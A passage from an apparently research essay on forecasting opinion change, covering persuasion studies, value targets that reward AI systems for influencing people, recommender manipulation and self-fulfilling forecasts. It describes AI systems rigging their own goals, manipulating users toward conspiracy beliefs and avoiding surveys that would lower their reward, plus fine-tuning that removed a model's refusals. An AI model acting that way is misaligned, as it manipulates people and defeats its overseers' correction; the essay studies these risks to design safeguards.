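If learning to forecast opinion change also made a model better at writing persuasively, that skill would be harder to control than the use of forecasts to choose between messages. A developer could create the skill by accident, and blocking users from scoring messages wouldn't remove it.

Before their second contest with the AI, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said instead. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Learning which conversations had worked may have helped them a little or not at all.

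Singh and colleagues came close to testing this in language models. They trained Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict how many likes a tweet would get and to write tweets that would get a given number. Its accuracy at picking the more popular of two tweets rose from about 50% to 78%. The rating of its writing also rose, from 877 to 1,195, close to GPT-4's 1,213. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins 64% of comparisons between them.

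Learning to predict may have helped the model write, but Singh and colleagues didn't train a version on prediction alone, so practice at writing could explain the whole improvement. The judge had learned from the same tweets as the models it judged, by much the same method, so it may have favoured their style, and human readers might disagree with its judgments.

Other researchers have trained models to persuade simulated audiences. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a small Llama model for moving another language model's stance, and it became more persuasive, even to models it hadn't trained against. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win simulated elections, which raised their vote share by 4.9% and the amount of disinformation by 22.3%. In both studies, the model writing the messages learned from an audience's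 reactions, as it would from a reward model. Neither result shows whether learning to forecast opinion change makes a model a better writer, or how real people would respond.

#### The October 2026 study of training stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, did use data from real readers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy web pages, which stopped it from refusing requests to be persuasive. They then trained it to write arguments for given claims, using arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic. The final stage, *preference optimization*, used pairs of arguments for the same claim. It raised the model's probability of writing the argument that had moved readers more, relative to its probability of writing the other.

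Each of the 835 participants read texts from one source on ten political issues. Their opinions shifted by an average of 0.103 points when the model had been trained only on conspiracy pages and 0.178 points when it had also been trained on arguments, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization raised the shift to 0.185 points, a further 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

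The final stage was the closest to forecasting, because it taught the model to tell more persuasive arguments from less persuasive ones. The training on arguments used only their text, not data on how well each had worked. Seeing arguments therefore helped the model, but learning which ones changed minds had no detectable benefit.

This is only weak evidence against transfer. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the final stage's effect runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the final stage could have helped almost as much as the one before it. Both stages also drew on the same arguments, which may have left little new to learn. The experiment may also not have been sensitive enough to detect persuasion. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, whereas a single message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points in Hackenburg and colleagues'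 2025 study.

#### A cleaner test

None of these experiments separates learning to forecast from other kinds of training. A clean test would train two copies of the same model on the same large set of messages, for the same number of steps. One copy would learn to predict each message's measured effect. The other would train with the effects shuffled among the messages, so that it couldn't learn what persuades.

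Before going further, testers should check that the first copy has become better at ranking new messages. If it hasn't, they could learn nothing about transfer from a null result. They should also mix the same ordinary writing tasks into both copies' training, because a model trained only to produce numbers may become worse at writing.

Each copy would then write messages on issues that were not in the training data, and testers would randomly assign readers to one of the two sets of messages. Each copy should write only one draft per message, because choosing among several would make the test measure selection as well as transfer. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 1 pp would take about 3,500 readers per copy. If the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 pp, using 200 messages from each copy would keep the error due to the choice of messages to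 about 0.15 pp.

### Reaching people, and how long the effect lasts

All of these gains assume that people read the message or take part in the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. For four weeks, 3,160 people used the researchers' own chatbot for everyday tasks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

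The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader set of three questions, the shifts were equivalent to about 1 and 12 points, respectively, on a 0–100 scale.

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one.

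A forecaster could improve the wording of those arguments, but it couldn't make people talk about economics. If selection increased both effects by a third, as it did for open models, it would add about 4 percentage points to the effect of the open conversation and 0.4 to the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument.

A determined company might do better than Velez and colleagues, who deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. Even so, people who had the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A forecaster that predicted suspicion as well as opinion change could help a company find arguments that users don't recognize as attempts to persuade them. Anyone testing a forecaster meant for a chatbot should therefore check whether it can predict when people will feel that someone is trying to persuade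 them.

Persuasive effects also fade, as follow-up surveys in three of these studies show:

| Study | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues (a separate test on social media) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

The studies used different issues and AI systems, so the figures don't form a single curve. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest, the AI's effect among people who answered the later survey fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

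If the 2.32 pp gain from selection faded as much as the AI's effect did in that contest, about 0.3 pp would remain after several months. Detecting that would take roughly 39,000 people per group, so few testers could measure the lasting gain directly. They also can't assume that the gain fades at the same rate as the rest of the effect, because a forecaster trained on ratings taken straight after a conversation will favour messages that work immediately, and the effects of those messages may not last.

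### A rule for judging the added risk

The risk to weigh is what someone could do with the forecaster beyond what they could do without it:

$$\text{added power} = \text{best effect with the forecaster} - \text{best effect without it}$$

To estimate the second term, testers should use the most persuasive model that the person could freely obtain, with a simple prompt. They should try both a plain request to persuade and an instruction to supply facts, since which prompt persuades better depends on the model. To estimate the first term, they should let the forecaster choose among messages from that model and any other writer the person could use.

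How useful a forecaster appears can depend on the baseline. In the 2025 study, selection added 3 pp to the small Llama model's effect, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o without a forecaster was still more persuasive than Llama with one. For someone who could use GPT-4o, the relevant gain was the 0.98 pp that selection added to GPT-4o's effect.

A model counts as freely available only if it will do the task in question. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, commercial chatbots almost never refused to argue for a policy, so they belong in the baseline for ordinary campaigning. They may refuse to write false claims about vaccines, so the right baseline for that use is the best open-weight model that will write them.

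The rule has a weakness when forecasters are approved one after another. Suppose each new forecaster adds 0.5 pp to what people can already do, and the baseline then rises to include it. Ten forecasters could each look harmless while together adding 5 pp. Whoever approves them should also compare each one with a baseline that contains no forecaster, and keep a record of the total.

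## Using forecasts in a value target without rewarding influence

Developers who build an AI system to serve people's future values can end up rewarding it for changing those values, depending on how they tie its target to what people think.

### Three proposals for using forecasts

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes serving what people would want if they knew more, rather than what they now ask for. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would act where those extrapolated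 wishes agree, and it might begin by designing its own replacement.

No survey could check such a forecast, because most people will never reach the state it describes. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a prediction to carry less weight the harder it would be to explain to people today. It should also lose weight faster as a reason to do something than as a reason to hold back. (Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky takes this rule out of the starting design and treats it as something humanity might choose for itself.)

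Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, want AI systems to learn how moral views change, so that they don't entrench today's mistakes. They trained versions of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time, and scored each model on 19 dimensions of value. ProgressGym then sets an AI system three tasks:

- *PG-Follow:* keep its own values close to people's values as those change.
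- *PG-Predict:* bring its own values close to those of later centuries, while history runs its recorded course.
- *PG-Coevolve:* interact with simulated people who learn from its answers. The score measures how close the people's values come to those of later centuries.

An *extrapolative* algorithm forecasts people's preferences by continuing their past trend, then trains the AI on the forecast. It's not clear that this helps. The highest score on PG-Predict, 31.7, went to an algorithm that used each century's own preferences without forecasting, while the best extrapolative algorithm scored 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models have a limited ability to reflect past trends in values.

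Ghenis would forecast what people would value if they had material abundance, good information, time to deliberate and freedom from political manipulation, rather than what they will value on a particular date. Ghenis uses the income gap in the GSS as a rough guide to the effect of abundance, since 67% of the highest-income quarter see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the lowest. An AI system would then prefer actions that do well across the whole range of forecast values. This is more modest than CEV, because the forecasts would inform public decisions about the system's target but not settle them. Ghenis would also forbid using a forecast to override people's explicit present preferences without a democratic mandate.

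### One policy and three targets

Suppose an AI system can carry out a policy and earns one point for every percentage point of public support for it. Forecasters expect 60% support if the system stays out of the debate. The system could raise support to 70% by campaigning.

Developers could measure support in three ways. They could use actual opinion, whatever it turns out to be. They could fix the figure at the forecast. Or they could use what opinion would have been without the AI. The table gives the system's score under each target, first if the forecast is right and then if support without the AI would really have been 45%:

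| Target | Forecast right: no campaign | Forecast right: campaign | Forecast wrong: no campaign | Forecast wrong: campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual opinion | 60 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Fixed forecast | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Opinion without the AI | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |

Under the actual-opinion target, the campaign earns ten points whether or not the forecast was right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how strong this incentive can be with an invented user, Bob. Bob hates conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it first shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. It breaks even on the second and comes out ahead on the third. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement already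 have much the same objective. They see a similar problem in training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, since a chatbot can raise a rating by persuading the rater.

Fixing the forecast removes the reward for campaigning, but any error in the forecast stays in the target. In the right-hand columns, the system carries out a policy as if 60% of people supported it, when most don't. An error of 15 points is plausible, since GPT-4o missed the 2024 GSS figure on same-sex relations by 14 points.

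The target based on opinion without the AI seems to solve both problems. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, make the same comparison with a goal written on a note in an envelope. An AI told to follow whatever note is there in an hour can choose its own goal by writing a new note, which it can't do if told to follow the note that was there an hour ago. It could instead be told to follow the note that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned it on. It could still write a note, but that wouldn't change its goal.

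They call a way of learning goals *riggable* if the AI's actions can push the expected result in some direction, and *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts outside the AI's control. Designers can make any riggable process uninfluenceable by using the result it would have produced under a fixed default behaviour, such as the AI doing nothing.

#### Estimating what nobody can observe

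Once the system is running, surveys record only opinion with the AI in the world. To find out what opinion would have been otherwise, someone has to estimate the system's influence and subtract it. If support would have been 60% and the campaign's true effect is 10 points, surveys show 70%. An estimated effect of 10 points gives back the right answer. An estimate of 6 points gives 64%, and the system earns 4 points for campaigning. In general,

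$$\text{reward for campaigning} = \text{true effect} - \text{estimated effect}$$

The safest-looking target therefore depends on an effect forecast, and it protects against rewarding influence only as far as that forecast is accurate. It isn't safe even if the forecast errors average zero, because the system can choose among campaigns. Suppose the estimates for 12 possible campaigns have errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A system that learned which campaign's effect was most underestimated would gain about 1.63 × 2, or 3.3 points, by running it. This is the same selection formula as before, but the system is now selecting for influence that the forecast misses.

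Developers can reduce their dependence on forecasts by keeping some randomly chosen people away from the system and surveying both them and users. With about 4,800 people in each group, the difference in support would have a standard error of 1 percentage point. This could work well for a new chatbot, but it would work badly for a system that writes much of the news or advises legislators, because people who never use it would still hear its arguments from those who do.

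Yudkowsky encountered a version of this problem with CEV, which predicts what people will regret, though its own decisions would be among the main influences on that future. He was still looking for a way to keep the calculation from being circular.

#### Reasons to campaign that remain

A system may gain from influencing people even if it can't change its target. If the policy needs a referendum, a system rewarded for carrying it out gains from winning the vote, however its developers measured support. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will keep encouraging him, and he will become a poet who dislikes being one. The AI has changed what he wants, even though its target stayed the same. The right target therefore removes the reward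 for changing the target itself, but developers still need separate limits on the system's methods.

PG-Coevolve shows how a forecast can make the problem worse. Its score goes up when people's values move toward those of later centuries, so an algorithm selected for a high score would be selected partly for its influence. In the policy example, this would be like rewarding the system for making a forecast of 60% support come true by raising support from its current 50%. The score makes sense in a simulation designed to study whether AI systems hold back moral change, where Qiu and colleagues need some measure of what happens to the people. If it were used as the reward for a deployed system, it would directly encourage persuasion. PG-Predict doesn't have this problem because the AI can't change the historical record.

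### Why a good target seems to need dangerous knowledge

None of the three targets distinguishes good reasons for a change from bad ones. Suppose support for the policy is 50% now and would reach 60% in ten years without the AI. The rise might break down like this:

| Cause of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| Older people die and younger ones replace them | 4 |
| People hear arguments that they would still accept after hearing the other side | 3 |
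| Misleading advertising | 2 |
| Fashion | 1 |

A trend forecast of 60% treats all ten points as if people had thought about the policy and endorsed it. Taking out advertising and fashion lowers the target to 57%. Taking out generational replacement as well lowers it to 53%. (Real causes interact, so their contributions wouldn't add up this neatly.)

The proposals all face this choice. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition might judge some ways that ideas spread not worth extrapolating, and gives the search for the most appealing trash-talk television as an example. ProgressGym measures progress by closeness to later centuries, so it gives credit for whatever won, by whatever means. Ghenis wants to know what people would value without political manipulation. That sounds like a trend forecast with a condition attached, but it is really an effect forecast:

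$$E[\text{opinion} \mid \text{manipulation removed}]$$

To calculate it, a forecaster has to know how much manipulation moves opinion and how much abundance does. The difference in opinion between richer and poorer respondents in the GSS would be a good guide to the effect of making everyone richer only if money caused it, and Ghenis acknowledges that education or city life might explain it instead.

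Removing the effects of propaganda from a forecast requires a model of how propaganda works, which a propagandist would also want. But if a developer doesn't build that model, the value target will count opinion changes caused by propaganda as moral progress.

The second difficulty is that someone has to decide which causes count, and better causal knowledge wouldn't solve that. Ghenis counts the long rise in acceptance of same-sex relations and discounts the recent fall. An opponent could call the rise a fashion spread by television and the fall a return to good sense. They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which rows to remove. Without an independent test of what counts as a good reason, a filter is likely to reproduce its designer's opinions.

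### Could less causal knowledge be enough?

The conflict is less severe for some causes of opinion change than for others. Removing the effect of generational replacement requires only the demographic baseline, which is no use to a persuader.

Removing the effect of advertising from the target takes more information, but still less than a campaign would want. Whoever maintains the target needs to know how many people saw misleading advertisements and how far these shifted their opinions on average, while a campaign choosing between messages needs to know which one works best. A forecaster that gives a single figure for all misleading advertisements can't rank them, so it doesn't help a campaign choose among them.

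Subtracting the average effect is not enough when the persuader chooses messages carefully. Suppose misleading advertisements move opinion by 2 pp on average, and a campaign uses its own forecaster to pick the most promising of 12. With the correlation of 0.5 and spread of 1.5 pp used earlier, the chosen ad will move opinion about 1.2 pp more than average. Subtracting 2 pp then leaves about 1.2 pp of the ad's effect in the target. An AI system that tests its messages on millions of users could exceed the average by much more. The conflict is therefore sharpest when someone is optimizing influence, including when that someone is the AI system itself.

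Coarse knowledge can also be harmful. Argument advantage is about as coarse as a causal model of opinion can be, but a campaigner can still use it to choose which kind of argument to make.

#### Asking people instead

Developers could also skip the causal model and ask people after they have had a real chance to think. Organizers could bring together a random sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them question experts on both sides and survey them at the end. If support for the policy starts at 50% and ends at 54%, the developers can use 54% without working out which argument changed people's minds.

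This fits Yudkowsky's rule for people, which he does not extend to a superintelligence. A person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Deliberation lets people hear the argument and answer for themselves.

It has practical limits. A sample of 300 people has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the four-point change in the example. The briefing material can bias the outcome, and an organizer with a good effect forecaster would know how to bias it. Participants' views also reflect their present lives, so a weekend of discussion can't show what they would think after decades of abundance.

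Developers could run a small number of these events and train a model on them to predict the results for new questions. That model would be an effect forecaster, since it would predict how opinion after deliberation differs from opinion without it. But if the procedure is fixed and the model takes only the question as input, nobody can use it to search for a persuasive message. Letting someone vary the briefing material would make that search possible. I expect this to be the best compromise for questions that ordinary people can come to understand in a few days.

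### Which changes of mind are legitimate?

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* looks for a test of legitimate opinion change that doesn't depend on whether the new opinion is a good one. In one example, Elsa and Daniel both come to love jazz, but something is wrong only with how Elsa's taste changed, so the difference can't be about the merits of jazz. The sequence proposes self-determination as the criterion, meaning how far a person was in charge of the process. On this view, an AI system can do wrong by causing illegitimate change or by preventing legitimate change, for example by holding people to views they would have outgrown.

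The criterion handles the clear cases, ruling out misleading advertising and allowing arguments that people weigh for themselves. Fashion is harder to place, since people choose to follow it but rarely examine why. Generational replacement hardly fits at all, because nobody changes their mind. The sequence acknowledges that self-determination doesn't settle every case. Surveys pose a further problem for forecasting, because they record what people think but not how they came to think it.

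In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that it is hard even to tell whether a person has changed their mind. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same pair changed 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult.

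The reasons seemed to differ. Some people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. But we can't distinguish the two from a record of choices alone. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it's unfair to do so, or may just want to finish the survey.

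Random changes matter less in a forecast of national opinion because many of them cancel out, though not completely. If one answer in ten is wrong by chance, true support of 60% appears as 58%. The problem is greater for a personal assistant that updates its target whenever its user says something new. Asking for reasons, and asking again on another day, would help in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a way to avoid judging legitimacy. The system may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. Bob before his conversion would object to the conspiracy theories, so the system can't show them. But some version of a person will object to almost anything, and in several of their examples the system is only permitted to do nothing.

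### Predicting influence in order to prevent it

Effect forecasts can also protect people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used them to estimate how a recommender would change its users before anyone deployed it. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and clicked, then used it to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.

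To decide which shifts to worry about, they compared each user's predicted preferences with two baselines. One was the user's preferences at the start. The other was how those preferences would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random, which stood in for having no recommender. They then trained one recommender for engagement alone and another to do well by the standards of the baselines too. The scores below measure how much users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

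| Trained for | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Engagement and both baselines | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The engagement-only recommender pushed users toward preferences that made them more predictable and so easier to please. Their eventual choices were worse than nothing by their original standards. The other recommender got about 14% less engagement but avoided most of that shift.

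The researchers simulated the users and designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Real people's preferences depend on much more than what a feed shows them. The experiment shows that the method can work with a good forecaster, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one good enough for real opinions.

Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders on the same learned model of users, and only the objective differed. The model is therefore dual-use, since anyone who obtained it could train the manipulative version.

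The model estimated the safer recommender's total score at 15.15, close to the true 15.52, but it estimated the engagement-only recommender's score at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. It ranked the two correctly but missed much of the harm done by the engagement-only recommender, which had learned to exploit the model. This pattern is to be expected when a system trains against a forecaster, so developers should check a penalty with evidence the system hasn't trained on.

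The choice of baseline matters as much as the forecast. A random feed isn't the same as no feed, and once AI is part of search, news and office work, nobody knows what public opinion would be like without it. A penalty on every departure from the baseline would help protect people from illegitimate change, but it would also discourage a system from making legitimate changes, such as correcting a false belief about vaccines.

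In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of the model does more harm than good, because systems that deal with people will affect their preferences anyway and developers can't limit an effect they don't model. They add that targeted influence is already easy, since developers can reward a system for the outcome they want. This defence suits their paper, which is theoretical and includes no trained forecaster. Whether an accurate model of real people's opinions does more harm than good depends on how much it adds to what persuaders can already do and on who can use it.

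### Design choices, in order

The forecaster should be built by an organization separate from the team responsible for the acting system, because a low estimate of the system's influence makes that team's product look better. The organization should also publish which causes it removes from the forecast and why, since that choice can change the target as much as any data. Ghenis similarly recommends disclosing the assumed conditions and letting a range of people help choose them.

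Developers also need to decide whether the acting system can query the forecaster. A system serving a target of 57% needs only that number, not a tool that scores its messages. A penalty on influence complicates this, because the system can learn something about what the forecaster detects from every penalty during training. Developers can limit this learning by using the forecaster only to evaluate finished systems, but then training does nothing to discourage influence. If they train with a penalty, they should keep a second forecaster, built from different data, out of training and run experiments with real people before deployment.

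The safest time to fix the target is before the system can affect any of the opinions that go into it. But a fixed forecast goes out of date, and renewing it can restore the reward for campaigning. Suppose developers reset the target every two years from ordinary polls. A campaign that raises support from 60% to 70% would add nothing to the system's reward before the next reset and ten points afterwards. Retraining on new opinions doesn't necessarily undo past influence, since Bob, now a believer, will ask for more conspiracy theories. Developers should therefore base each renewal on people the system hasn't reached, or subtract its estimated influence, and they should set the date and formula in advance.

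The hardest choice is how to correct errors. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can influence the people who make the changes. Yet a target that nobody can modify keeps its mistakes permanently. One of their simulations shows a subtler danger, that an agent can gain by avoiding information. The agent had to ask its parents whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. It could predict that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked, its goal was an even mixture of the two, so it never asked and pursued banking. A system whose target changes with each survey could likewise gain by delaying a survey that it expects to lower its reward.

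The system should therefore have no influence over when surveys happen or who makes corrections, and the developers should decide beforehand what would trigger a correction. One natural trigger is a survey result outside the forecast's 90% interval. In Ghenis's tests, however, such intervals contained the result only about 40–50% of the time, so developers would have to widen them first, or half or more of the surveys would trigger a correction at that rate.

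When the trigger goes off, the system should stop acting on the forecast, put off anything irreversible and wait for people to review the target. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that an early AI that finds humanity's wishes too unpredictable should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. If the system has to keep working in the meantime, it can use what people say they want now. But that is the actual-opinion target, which rewards the system for campaigning, so the opinion data should come from people the system hasn't reached or from the last survey before its deployment.

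## Deciding what to publish, what to answer and who gets access

A forecaster can influence opinion through what its operator releases, even if it belongs to a separate organization and the AI system whose target it informs cannot reach it. The operator decides which forecasts to publish, which questions to answer for outsiders and whether anyone else may have a copy of the model.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

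Suppose many voters will back a measure only if they think it can win. Support ends at 40% if the published forecast is below 50%, and at 60% otherwise. Forecasts of 40% and 60% would both come true, so a forecaster who aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even though the measure fails with the first and passes with the second. Updating the forecast from new polls doesn't help, because the choice of first forecast determines the result. A first forecast of 55% produces 60% support, so the next forecast is 60% and nothing changes after that. A first forecast of 48% leads to 40% in the same way.

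Voters might instead rally to the underdog, so that support ends at 60% if the forecast is below 50% and at 40% otherwise. Then no forecast comes true. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting faced this problem in general, because any forecast published with authority would cause activity that changed the outcome.

In 1954, Herbert Simon (writing about elections) and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (writing about prices) found a condition that guarantees that a correct public forecast exists. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. Let $R(f)$ be the outcome when the published forecast is $f$, both from 0 to 1. A forecast stays correct once announced if $R(f) = f$. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change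 in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the error must be zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1. The underdog example has no correct forecast because its outcome jumps at 50%.

A forecast that stays correct isn't always the one a forecaster would have made in private. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If $p$ is the favourite's chance of winning when nobody publishes a forecast, publishing $f$ changes it to

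$$R(f) = 0.5\,\psi + (1-\psi)\,p, \qquad \psi = 4(f - 0.5)^2$$

With $p$ at 90%, publishing a forecast of 90% cuts the favourite's chance to 64%. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is about 78%. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore publish 78%, which would lower the favourite's chance by 12 points.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. In their framework, the data depend on which model someone has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing a forecaster's error *learning*, which fits the forecast to the world as it is, and *steering*, which changes the world to fit the forecast. If $g$ is the forecast now in use and $L$ measures error, the error after publishing $f$ is

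$$L(f, R(f)) = \underbrace{L(f, R(g))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{L(f, R(f)) - L(f, R(g))}_{\text{steering}}$$

In the first example, the current forecast and support are both 40%. A forecast of 60% is off by 20 points when measured against today's data. Publishing it moves support to 60%, and the steering term removes all 20 points of error.

Rewarding accuracy can favour one outcome over another. Suppose support will end at 40% or 80%, whichever figure the forecaster publishes, and the forecaster must also guess how each person will vote. With no other information about individuals, its best option is to guess the majority vote for everyone, which is wrong for 40% of people if support ends at 40% and for 20% if it ends at 80%. Training that rewards correct guesses would favour publishing 80%, because lopsided opinion is easier to predict.

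A forecaster with a good record may still have influenced opinion. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can efficiently find public forecasts that pass a broad range of calibration tests, no matter how the forecasts affect the outcome. (Calibration means, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) The proof allows random forecasts, which avoids the problem of jumps. In the underdog example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50%. The forecasts would average 49.95% and support would average 50%, but each forecast would miss by about 10 points. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass the tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. To detect influence, testers have to compare people who have seen the forecast with people who haven't.

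### How far published figures sway people

Experiments have found much weaker reactions than the 40-or-60 example assumes. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. After some unrelated questions, they showed participants a figure for national support and asked again. They described the figure as an average of the best polls, but had drawn it at random between 20% and 80%. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% raised participants' own support by 8.1 percentage points.

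The effect varied by issue, from 13.5 points on free trade to 6.3 on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 on public financing of elections. The last two were not statistically significant. Free trade divided the parties least, and people knew least about what others thought of it. In the fitted model, the effect also shrinks as opinions get stronger, from about 19 points for someone who started at 50 to none for someone who started at 0 or 100.

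An effect of 8.1 points for a 60-point change is about 0.14 points per point. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* has a second formula that shows what this means for a false forecast. If $s$ is support without a forecast and $\alpha$ is the pull of the published figure, then

$$R(f) = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)s, \qquad \text{error} = f - R(f) = (1-\alpha)(f - s)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.14, a forecast that is 10 points too high raises support by 1.4 points and still misses by 8.6. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, it would raise support by 9 points and miss by only 1. So the more a forecast shifts support, the harder it is to tell from the result that the forecast was false.

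Forecasts of 40% and 60% can both come true only if each additional point in the forecast raises support by an average of one point. That is about seven times the average effect in the experiment and three times the effect on undecided participants. An effect that large could still occur where people gain by acting together, such as when workers will join a strike only if they expect enough others to join.

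Rothschild and Malhotra conclude that polls can set off cascades, in which a majority grows because people hear about it. Their estimate suggests that most cascades would be short. If an event raises support by 5 points, publishing that rise would add 0.7 points, publishing the new figure would add another 0.1, and the total increase would level off at about 5.8. This assumes that later polls have the same effect per point as the first, which the experiment didn't test.

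*The problem of feedback loops* (Arnesen, 2018) describes a direct test with the Norwegian Citizen Panel in 2015. Each group of respondents saw how the previous group had answered, while a matching control group saw no figures. About nine in ten people supported compulsory measles vaccination and six in ten supported taking more Syrian refugees, whether or not they had seen the figures, so no loop developed. This result is compatible with Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, because the Norwegians saw real results, which may have surprised them less than random figures surprised the Americans. Someone who expected 50% and reads 60% should move by only about 1.4 points.

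Dahlgaard et al., in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior*, also report a bandwagon effect among Danish voters choosing between parties, and no evidence that it differed between social groups. An operator therefore can't assume that a forecast is safe just because its readers are well educated.

A forecast of opinion change tells people where opinion is heading, but there is only weak evidence that this moves them more than hearing its present level. *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026) combined 79 studies in which people heard that an environmentally friendly behaviour was becoming more common or more approved of. The correlations with behaviour were between 0.03 and 0.10, so the messages explained at most 1% of the variation. They worked better when they described people in general rather than a specific group, and when they described change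 over a short period. This suggests that a forecast of national opinion next year would sway readers more than a forecast for one age group in 2050.

Even small averages like these may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 trials of messages about what other people do or approve of, with 85,759 participants. The messages had a small effect on health behaviour, but it disappeared after a correction for publication bias. But habits such as drinking are harder to change than survey answers, so a forecast could still have some effect on stated opinions.

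Forecasts can change a result without changing anyone's opinion. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them and lowered turnout. Expressing a narrow lead as a chance of winning makes it look safe. If a forecaster expects 52% of voters to back a measure, with a standard error of 2 points, the measure has an 84% chance of passing. Supporters have less reason to vote if they see the 84% figure than if they see the 52% figure.

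A forecast that people trust can also damage trust in the real result. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports a survey in which more than a third of likely American voters said they would trust an election less if its result contradicted the betting odds on prediction markets. People don't always react as they say they would, but a public forecaster that got a close referendum wrong could give the losing side a grievance.

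### What to publish, and when

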